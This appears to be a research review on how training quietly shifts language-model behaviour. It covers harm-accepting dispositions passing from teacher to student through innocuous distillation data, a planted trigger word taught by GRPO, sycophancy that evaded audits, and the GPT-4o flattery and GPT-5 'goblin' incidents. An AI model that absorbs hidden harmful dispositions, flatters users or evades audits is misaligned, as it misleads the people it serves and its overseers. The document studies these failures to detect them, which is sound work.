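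Both teachers and the original model then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, which left nearly 7,000. The replies contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The harm-accepting teacher's replies supplied 3.7 million loss-bearing tokens and the harm-avoiding teacher's 3.9 million. The table shows how often the students avoided harm on ManagerBench:

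| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students reproduced between about half and nearly nine tenths of the 31.4-point gap between the teachers. Their task results looked good. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 36.5% to at least 54.8% with each of the three teachers.

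The usual comparison with the model before training would also have missed the problem. None of the students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm significantly less than before training, and Ministral-8B avoided it significantly more. Distillation from the original teacher raised harm avoidance in all three students, but most or all of that rise was missing when the teacher was harm-accepting. As in Kaplan's experiments, the shift appears only when the model is compared with a reference model that had the same training without the suspected cause.

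Neither of two tests of harmful requests ranked the students consistently by teacher, so these other safety tests were not a substitute. The effect was weaker with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, where the gaps were about 14, 6 and 0.3 points. It still appeared in on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored the students' own replies.

#### Which words diverge

Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the replies, or roughly 75,000 tokens per teacher. Tang and Yen suggest that the share is lower than in number sequences because a worked solution leaves less room for arbitrary choices. The words themselves reveal little:

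| Word | Share of its uses that diverge, harm-accepting teacher | Same share, harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| spread | 38.3% | 0% |
| how | 34.9% | 0% |
| rather | 29.4% | 0% |
| hold | 0% | 38.7% |
| outcome | 0.9% | 27.6% |
| held | 0% | 24.1% |

The most frequent divergence tokens were even more ordinary. In the harm-avoiding teacher's replies, "the" alone accounted for about 12,000 of them. None of the 40 most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher related to harm or safety. A word filter would also fail because most uses of "how" are not divergence tokens, even for the harm-accepting teacher.

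To test whether these positions matter, Tang and Yen left them out of the loss and compared the result with leaving out equally many random positions:

| Left out of the loss | Gap in Qwen2.5-7B | Gap in Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Accuracy on science questions didn't change significantly. The result is convincing for Granite but less so for Qwen. When Tang and Yen repeated the unmasked training with two other random seeds, Qwen's gap was 18.7 points in one run and 23.2 in the other, so a gap of 19.6 could be ordinary variation. Granite's smallest unmasked gap was 16.7 points, well above 9.5.

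Part of the gap may remain because the definition depends only on each teacher's most likely word. If only two words are possible at a position, and the first teacher gives one of them a probability of 51% while the second gives it 49%, the position can count as a divergence token, although the KL divergence there is only 0.0008 nats. If the probabilities are 90% and 55%, both teachers favour the same word and the position doesn't count, although the divergence is 0.29 nats. Tang and Yen's teachers sampled their words from such probabilities, so their replies could reflect both kinds of difference. Masking the positions with the largest per-token divergence might therefore remove more of the gap.

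#### Rewriting, mixing and later safety training

Tang and Yen also had other models rewrite the teachers' replies. The students of the two teachers still differed significantly in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. After rewriting by Qwen2.5-7B, about two thirds of the original divergence words were still divergence tokens.

Mixing worked better. Tang and Yen replaced part of the harm-accepting teacher's data with the original teacher's replies to the same questions:

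| Replies from the original teacher | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 39.3% | 47.4% | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 44.7% |

Counting training tokens by their source thus predicted the behaviour fairly well, at least up to the point where the original teacher's replies made up most of the data. Counting them by content would have given the same figure in every column.

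Safety training after distillation removed only part of the difference. After direct preference optimisation on general safety data, Granite avoided harm in 65.5% of cases if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and in 72.5% if it had learned from the original teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on safe replies reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in every student.

The gradient argument can't fully explain these results, because the students didn't share the teachers' starting weights. The replies were also ordinary prose, which may express an attitude to risk in ways that a word list misses but another model can learn. *Imprinting* is therefore good evidence that a disposition can pass through harmless-looking answers, but weaker evidence that it does so by the same mechanism as the owl preference.

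### When nobody suspects the trait

Tang and Yen could find the divergence tokens because they had built both teachers. A developer who buys data from an outside supplier has no harm-avoiding version of the supplier's model to compare with it, and would make one only after suspecting that the model accepts harm. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to masking divergence tokens and to the other existing defences.

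It may be enough to guess the right kind of preference, because comparison with a teacher that loves owls can reveal the divergence tokens of one that loves cats. A developer with access to the teacher could also avoid guessing by comparing it with the model it was made from. But that comparison would mark every position where the two models differ, including differences that reflect better mathematics or another writing style. Any two different models have some divergence tokens, so finding them isn't a warning sign, and a list of them headed by "the" doesn't show what the preference is.

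If the developer does suspect a trait, asking the student about it and counting the answers is simpler. Divergence tokens are more useful for tracing a shift after a behavioural test has found it. The test should also cover similar traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire a preference similar to the teacher's. For instance, some of Nief and colleagues' students said they liked wolverines when their teacher liked wolves.

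Egan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't start from a suspicion. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each. Each copy's weight change contains a part due to the task, which varies, and a part due to the teacher's trait, which should be nearly constant. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average weight change and $S$ the covariance matrix of the changes. The estimated direction of the trait is

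$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose the changes have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 along a skill, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 along the trait, and that the two vary independently. The average change points mostly toward the skill. Dividing each mean by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the resulting direction points almost entirely toward the trait. The developer then amplifies that direction in the model and reads the model's output. Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences without labels. However, it requires several datasets from the same teacher, and it always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unusual trait.

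*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looks for the trait in a single student's LoRA update by comparing the update with directions that stand for particular words. Madl's tool compares the student with its starting model and lists tokens that have become unusually probable. Both approaches suit preferences that a word can name, such as an animal or a brand. Madl also trained students on data from a sycophantic teacher and masked the words that mark agreement or correction from the loss. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and none of the four audits he tried detected it.

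## Reinforcement learning that changes few tokens

The two teachers with opposite attitudes to risk chose different words at only about 2% of positions. Reinforcement learning can also leave most of a model's next-token predictions nearly unchanged, even when its results change a lot. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after such training. Accuracy had at least doubled, but most of the two models' next-token predictions were nearly the same. The researchers then swapped tokens between the models to test whether the few large differences caused the gain.

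### Measuring divergence along a fixed reply

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and two models trained from it. One of these, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and allows larger increases in a token's probability. The test problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

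The trained model first wrote a reply. Both models then read that reply and gave their next-token distributions at every position, always after the same earlier tokens. If $b_t$ is the base model's distribution at position $t$ and $r_t$ the trained model's, the JS divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}_t=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,m_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(r_t\,\|\,m_t),\qquad m_t=\tfrac12(b_t+r_t)$$

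Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the models agree and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the statistics as they can with KL divergence.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and at more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a reply, fell in the middle, and rose slightly towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, but individual replies had spikes throughout.

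At the changed positions, the trained model usually favoured words the base model already ranked highly. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The word itself doesn't reliably indicate whether divergence is high. "The" was one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence.

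Meng and colleagues also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through its DAPO training. They measured every checkpoint on the same replies, written by the final checkpoint. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew fastest, while most tokens stayed relatively stable. A developer could plot these percentiles next to the mean, but would have to choose them carefully. In SimpleRL, more than 98% of positions have near-zero divergence, so even the 95th percentile must be near zero. A single decision token in a 200-token reply is 0.5% of the positions, so a change confined to that token might not move the 99th percentile either.

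Before computing the divergence, the researchers cut each distribution down to its most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach 70% of the probability. This cut matters more for measuring changes in conduct than in mathematics. Suppose the probability of opening with a tool call rises from 10% to 28%, while the probability of opening with a plain answer falls from 90% to 72%. The plain answer stays above 70%, so it is the only token kept both times and the divergence is exactly zero. Without the cut, it would be 0.027. Zero is correct if the models also sample with this cut-off, as they did in the experiment, because neither would ever open with the tool call, but it is wrong if they sample from the full distribution. The researchers found the same overall pattern without the cut, so the cut doesn't explain why so few positions changed.

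They also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning of the same base model and found that fine-tuning changed many more positions. However, the supervised examples were solutions derived from DeepSeek-R1, a different model, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text. The additional changes may therefore be due to DeepSeek-R1's style as much as to the training method.

### Swapping tokens during generation

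A large divergence doesn't show that a token matters, so Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the base and trained models. In one direction, the base model wrote the reply, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, they took the next token from the trained model and let the base model continue from there. In the other direction, the trained model wrote the reply and the base model supplied the high-divergence tokens. They also limited the number of swaps, after which the model writing the reply finished alone, to measure how accuracy depends on the number of swaps.

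| Test, training and accuracy before and after | Swaps that recover the gain | Swaps that erase it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL (8% → 26%) | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO (8% → 45%) | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL (5% → 13%) | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO (5% → 32%) | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

The counts are averages per reply and exclude draws in which both models picked the same token. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, starting with the first few. In a control with DAPO on AIME 2024, inserting the trained model's tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

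This is causal evidence that a small share of positions produces the gain in accuracy. The exact counts are less informative, because the researchers used a different threshold for each combination of model and test. The software also swaps tokens in order from the start of the reply, so a better choice of positions might need fewer swaps. The evidence for recovery is stronger than the evidence for collapse. On AIME 2025, swaps in the SimpleRL model pushed accuracy below 4%, lower than the base model alone, so mixing two models may itself reduce accuracy. The random control tested only recovery.

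An experiment's design can also guarantee that the trained model's accuracy is recovered. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had the base model write by greedy decoding and replaced its token wherever the trained model's first choice differed. This reportedly reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it must, because the resulting text is what the trained model would write by greedy decoding. The experiment does show that replacements were needed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, in models trained with either GRPO or PPO, an older algorithm. In the control, replacing tokens with random picks from the base model's top 20 did not improve accuracy, but many of those picks were probably poor continuations.

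### The opening word and the later choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by letting the base model draw its tokens at random wherever the two first choices agreed. They used Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems, with 16 replies to each. The trained model's first choice replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Every such reply began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so they also tested how much that word does alone:

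| Who writes the reply | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced in by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

One word recovered about a third of the gain. That figure is uncertain, since starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied from 8.2% to 10.3% across runs. The later swaps added another 5.2 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6, so the opening doesn't account for the whole gain.

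Nobody could have predicted the later positions from the words. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct replies to problems that the base model had always failed. About three quarters of the swaps were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words that open a reply or signal a pause or a recheck. The rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed points made the model worse, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per reply.

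Replacing a few tokens can also change the text a lot, because each swap changes everything written after it. On its own, the base model wrote 3,248 tokens per reply on average. With 4% of its tokens replaced, it wrote 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found large disagreements at about 8% of tokens, most of them early in the reply. They replaced single tokens from a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with tokens from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. These swaps also improved the small model's answers, but the improvement reflects the larger model's ability as well as the effect of training, so it is weaker evidence of what training changed.

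### Why summed token penalties miss part of the effect

If one token can redirect a reply, a penalty meant to keep the model near its reference should account for that token's effect on later divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the usual practice of estimating the sequence-level KL divergence as a sum of per-token terms. That sum gives the right value by the chain rule from the first section, but differentiating each term separately gives only part of the gradient.

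Let $\rho_s$ be the new model's probability for token $s$ divided by the reference model's. The full gradient is

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\rho_s\Bigr)\nabla\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

Each token's weight includes the log ratios of all later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that the token-by-token version keeps only the token's own log ratio.

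An invented example with two-token replies shows the consequence. The first token opens either a tool call or a plain answer. In a call, the second token chooses tool A or tool B. In a plain answer, the second token is always the same. The reference model opens with a call 10% of the time and chooses tool A in 10% of its calls. The reward is 1 for tool A, 0 for tool B and 0.5 for a plain answer. Training maximises the mean reward minus 0.2276 times the KL divergence from the reference model, with the coefficient chosen to give round results.

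With either gradient, training raises tool A from 10% to 90% of calls, because no later token depends on that choice. The average reward for a call is then 0.9, which is 0.4 more than for a plain answer. But the call also adds a divergence of $0.8\ln 9=1.76$ nats at the second token, for a penalty of $0.2276\times1.76=0.4$. This cancels the gain in reward, so calling a tool more often has no net benefit.

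| After training | Full gradient | Token-by-token gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that use tool A | 90% | 90% |
| Replies that open with a call | 10% | 39% |

The token-by-token gradient leaves out the first token's effect on the divergence at the second, so the log-odds of a call rise by $0.4/0.2276=1.76$ and the call rate nearly quadruples. The training code would still report the correct KL divergence, so the penalty would appear to be working.

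The full gradient is hard to estimate because the software has to sample replies, as it does for the divergence itself, and the weight on an early token then includes the noise from every later token. If the log ratios of 199 later tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is as large as the log ratio of a token whose probability has quadrupled.

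Tang and Munos found a second error in common training code, which affects even a single token. Some code differentiates the sampled log ratio directly, which gives a gradient that is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. For example, if a model makes a call 40% of the time, the derivative with respect to the call's logit is 0.6 when it makes one and −0.4 when it doesn't, so the average is $0.4\times0.6-0.6\times0.4=0$. Another popular estimate has less variance, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models reversed.

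How much this matters depends on how far training moves the model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics under a KL penalty, it stayed close to its reference, and the reversed penalty gave nearly the same results as the correctly directed one. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, the full gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster than the best token-by-token version, and reducing the gradient's noise helped further. They measured divergence and reward but did not test the effect on any particular behaviour.

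### Tracing a planted word to its source

Swaps identify tokens that matter in a reply, but not the training replies that taught the model to choose them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* tests whether gradients can find those. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct so that its cause would be known, and released the test as BehaviorTrace:

1. Ten supervised examples taught the model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".
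2. GRPO then trained the model for 1,000 steps.
3. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the replies could earn a large bonus by containing QZXBT.
4. The replies that earned the bonus are the ones that an attribution method should find.

Models trained with three random seeds wrote QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. In a similar earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the boosted replies and retrained. This made the behaviour 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect. The bonus therefore strengthened the behaviour, although in that experiment it was available throughout training.

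Ranking training steps by gradient size alone did about as well as methods that targeted the behaviour. This is because GRPO scores each reply relative to others in its group, so a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient. The bonus makes rewards unequal and the gradient larger, whatever behaviour the bonus rewards. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method was close to chance because all replies in a step shared one gradient, so no method could tell the replies apart.

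Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each reply, using new replies from the step 100 checkpoint because the training logs hadn't kept the text. Each reply's score was the cosine between its gradient and a target, which was the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus that of the same sentence with a neutral word instead. By step 100, 82% to 93% of the replies contained QZXBT, so those without it were less probable text, and Nautiyal also corrected for fluency. The AUROC in the table below measures how well the score separates replies with QZXBT from those without it in the same group, and guessing again gives 0.5.

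A final test used only the gradient at the QZXBT token. One target used QZXBT where it occurred in the model's replies, and a control target used QZXBT inserted at the start of a reply.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, gradient direction (AUROC) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Whole reply, gradient size only (AUROC) | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| QZXBT token, target from real replies (cosine) | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
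| QZXBT token, artificial target (cosine) | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

Nautiyal set the success criteria in advance. For whole replies, gradient direction had to beat both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. It failed on all three seeds. On seed 1 it came close, with an interval 0.152 wide, but the AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on a fresh set of replies from the same model. For the single token, the interval for the first target had to lie above 0.05 and the interval for the artificial target below it, and both conditions were met on all three seeds.

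Averaging explains at least part of the difference. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens with orthogonal gradients of equal size, and only the QZXBT token's gradient points towards the target, with a cosine of 0.23. The cosine for the whole reply is then $0.23/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.03$.

Nautiyal warns that the positive result concerns only a single token, for which the model uses the same vector at input and output. Gradients that make this token more likely all change that vector, so some alignment is expected. The test also compared gradients at QZXBT with a target built from QZXBT. It didn't rank the training replies, so it doesn't show that token-level gradients would find the boosted ones. A text search for QZXBT would find nearly all of them. Attribution would be more useful for a behaviour without fixed wording, such as sycophancy, which can spread across a whole reply. Nautiyal leaves open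 whether the signal would hold in that case.

### From mathematics to conduct

A developer could use the same swapping method to test behaviour, by inserting a fine-tuned model's tokens into the original model's replies and counting refusals or tool calls instead of correct answers. In a similar test described earlier, making a base model start with an apology removed nearly all of its harmful answers, so a few tokens can decide whether a model refuses. But in another, correcting only the first token of a student model that called tools too often just delayed its calls, so a test of behaviour would also have to swap later tokens and score the whole reply.

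The finding that few positions change is less certain to carry over. Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but they swapped tokens only on AIME, and they rewarded correct answers in their main experiments. A reward based on people's ratings could favour warmth, confidence or length, and change many tokens slightly. A reward that favours particular words, like the one behind the goblins in the next section, would be closer to the case of Nautiyal's planted token.

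Checking only the positions where the base model is uncertain may also miss important changes. In the models Akgül and colleagues studied, the changes occurred at such positions, and an entropy threshold of 1.2 nats located many of them without the trained model. But a chat model that refuses a harmful request with 98% probability has an entropy of only about 0.1 nats over that choice, so this search would skip the token at which the refusal is lost. Comparing the two models at every position would find it, provided the test prompts include harmful requests.

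## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery in 2025 and goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

ChatGPT is trained partly with rewards that depend on what users like or on how well a reply fits a chosen personality. Such rewards have twice changed the model's behaviour in ways that OpenAI understood only after release. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. From November 2025, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI has published an account of each incident, but no loss curves or divergences. Evaluations and user ratings are known to have looked healthy, but it is not known whether training metrics did.

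### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

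OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update changed how training used memory, fresher data and user feedback, and it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

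Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below an honest one, and three changes to the reward each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.2. Any one change leaves the flattering reply 0.3 points behind, so training makes flattery rarer, but all three together put it 0.1 points ahead, so training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked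 it. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

#### Ratings that reward the problem

In earlier cases, an average hid a change because the relevant tokens or questions made up a small part of the average. User ratings have a different weakness, since people may prefer replies that harm them. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still rated the validating assistants higher. Splitting the A/B results into smaller groups might therefore not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, because each group could have liked it.

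General benchmarks can also miss these behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and they affirmed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. But a dedicated sycophancy score is still an average. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5, which Wu and colleagues cite, gave a mean sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 over roughly 4,000 automated investigations, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. A mean of 1.60 could come from mild flattery in most conversations or from about 93% of conversations scoring 1 and 7% scoring 10, and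 a developer would want to know which.

### Sycophancy in the checkpoints of open models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so nobody outside the company can measure when the flattery appeared. Some open models do have public checkpoints from each stage. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. These include OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, whose developers published versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Each trial has four steps:

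1. The model reads a short first-person account and has to say whether the act was wrong or acceptable. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.
2. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answers.
3. The user states the opposite opinion without giving a reason. In the control condition, the user makes a neutral remark instead.
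4. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read its probability for each of the two words.

Let $f_r(u)$ be the probability that the model abandons the planted verdict $r$ after the user's remark $u$. The measure of capitulation is

$$S=\frac12\sum_{r}\bigl[f_r(\text{opposing})-f_r(\text{neutral})\bigr]$$

averaged over 240 accounts. The control is necessary because a model may drop a verdict that it never held. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. Without the subtraction, all of that would have counted as sycophancy.

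In the finished OLMo-3 7B base model, $S$ was 0.54, so an opposing opinion made the model 54 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Most of this tendency appeared late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions and $S$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. Most of the other models also yielded to users before any post-training, which then raised or lowered $S$, typically by about 0.11.

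Whether post-training raises or lowers capitulation can depend on the subject. Post-training for the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B lowered capitulation on the moral accounts. But on a second set of 240 factual claims, $S$ rose from 0.39 in the base model to 0.50 in the Instruct version and 0.68 in the Think version. On the same claims, $S$ rose from 0.06 to 0.12 in Tülu-3 8B and fell from 0.20 to 0.13 in Tülu-3 70B.

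These results are compatible with OpenAI's account. If a model tends to yield before fine-tuning, a reward may restrain it, and weakening that reward could let the tendency return. But the study can't confirm OpenAI's account, because one-word verdicts on a stranger's cookies are very different from the praise and emotional validation in the GPT-4o incident.

#### Similar averages, different questions

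Two models with the same $S$ can change their verdicts on different questions when given an opposing opinion. Huang and Cai compared Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model, both trained from Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model.

They then tested when a released model acquires its own pattern of weak points. For each checkpoint, they predicted how strongly the released model would yield on each question, first from the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure and then with its behaviour under pressure added. The score is the share of the remaining error that the added information removes:

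$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error with pressure data}}{\text{squared error without it}}$$

A score of 0 means the checkpoint's reaction to pressure did not help with the prediction, and 1 means the prediction was perfect. The last column uses a sibling model, which has the same base but different training.

| Released model, moral accounts | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Best sibling |
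|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

So how much a model yields is largely set before post-training, but which questions it yields on depends on its own fine-tuning. The high scores after DPO are partly unsurprising, because only a stage of reinforcement learning separates those checkpoints from the released models, and that stage changed the pattern little. The low scores for siblings are more informative, because they mean that a list of risky questions from one model can't safely be reused for another, even if both started from the same weights.

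The researchers looked for the 48 questions on which the released Tülu-3 70B model yielded most. Using its DPO checkpoint, they identified 90% of them, or about 43. Using a sibling model, they identified half, and random selection would have found about 10. Developers can therefore reuse good questions from the previous checkpoint after a small update, though a new reward may create weak points that the old list doesn't cover. The study doesn't isolate which part of post-training sets the pattern, because the data, objective and length of training all changed together.

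### A rise in one word after GPT-5.1

Sycophancy has a research literature, but nobody had an evaluation for how often a model mentions goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

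OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and it doesn't say how common the words were. Suppose that "goblin" rose from 1 reply in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000. In an evaluation with 1,000 prompts, the expected number of replies containing the word would rise from 0.1 to about 0.3. By the formula that Kaplan used for minimum detectable drift, a developer would need about 96,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. ChatGPT produces that many replies, but few evaluations do.

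A comparison of probabilities would hardly register the change either. With these invented rates, it contributes

$$0.000275\,\ln 2.75-0.000175\approx 0.0001\ \text{nats}$$

to the sequence-level divergence of a reply, about 3,000 times less than the quadrupled tool calls in the first section. OpenAI itself contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

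The percentage also depends on what one counts. Wu and colleagues distinguish the share of replies that contain a word from its occurrences per thousand words, because longer replies have more chances to contain it. If GPT-5.1's replies had been 20% longer, a rise of 175% per reply would be a rise of only 129% per word. They also recommend counting separately the uses that the context doesn't justify. If half of the original uses of "goblin" came from conversations about fantasy games and the rate of those uses stayed constant, unjustified uses would have risen from 0.5 to 2.25 per 10,000 replies, which is 4.5 times as many. OpenAI reports neither the rate per word nor the rate of unjustified uses.

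### Splitting the rate by personality

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was much larger, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, added a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy replies were a small part of ChatGPT's output but contained most of its goblins:

| | Nerdy | All other replies | Total |
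|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies | 2.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Mentions per reply, relative to the overall rate | 26.7 | 0.34 | 1 |

The last row divides the second by the first. The ratio between the two groups is

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}=\frac{26.7}{0.34}\approx 78$$

Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies. This ratio doesn't depend on the overall rate of mentions, which is missing. If that rate was 1 per 1,000 replies, Nerdy replies had about 27 mentions per 1,000 and other replies about 0.34.

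The pooled rate, which combines all replies, is a weighted average of the two:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=0.025\,r_{\text{Nerdy}}+0.975\,r_{\text{other}}$$

If both groups had started at the same rate and only Nerdy had changed, doubling the Nerdy rate would have raised the pooled rate by 2.5%. The full 78-fold increase would have roughly tripled it. Someone who saw only the pooled rate couldn't tell whether every user was getting slightly more goblins or a few were getting many more.

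The pooled rate can also fall without any change to the model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If replies to former Nerdy users then had the same rate as other replies, the pooled rate would have fallen by about two thirds with the same weights. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, and its rate was even higher than GPT-5.4's.

This kind of split shows where a behaviour is concentrated but not why. The Nerdy prompt told the model to undercut pretension through playful language, which could produce some mentions of goblins without any training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy. Sending the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the difference between users. Data can also be split only by attributes that someone has recorded, and splitting by country or subscription might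 have shown nothing.

### The reward that favoured creature words

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches ChatGPT to follow personality instructions, because mentions had grown from one model to the next. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared the rewards of replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of replies to the same task without either word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

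Comparing replies to the same task matters because some tasks receive higher rewards than others and may also invite more talk of monsters. A consistent difference in reward between replies with and without a certain word shows whether training makes the word more or less common. The comparison therefore serves as a proxy for the sign of the gradient, without computing any gradients.

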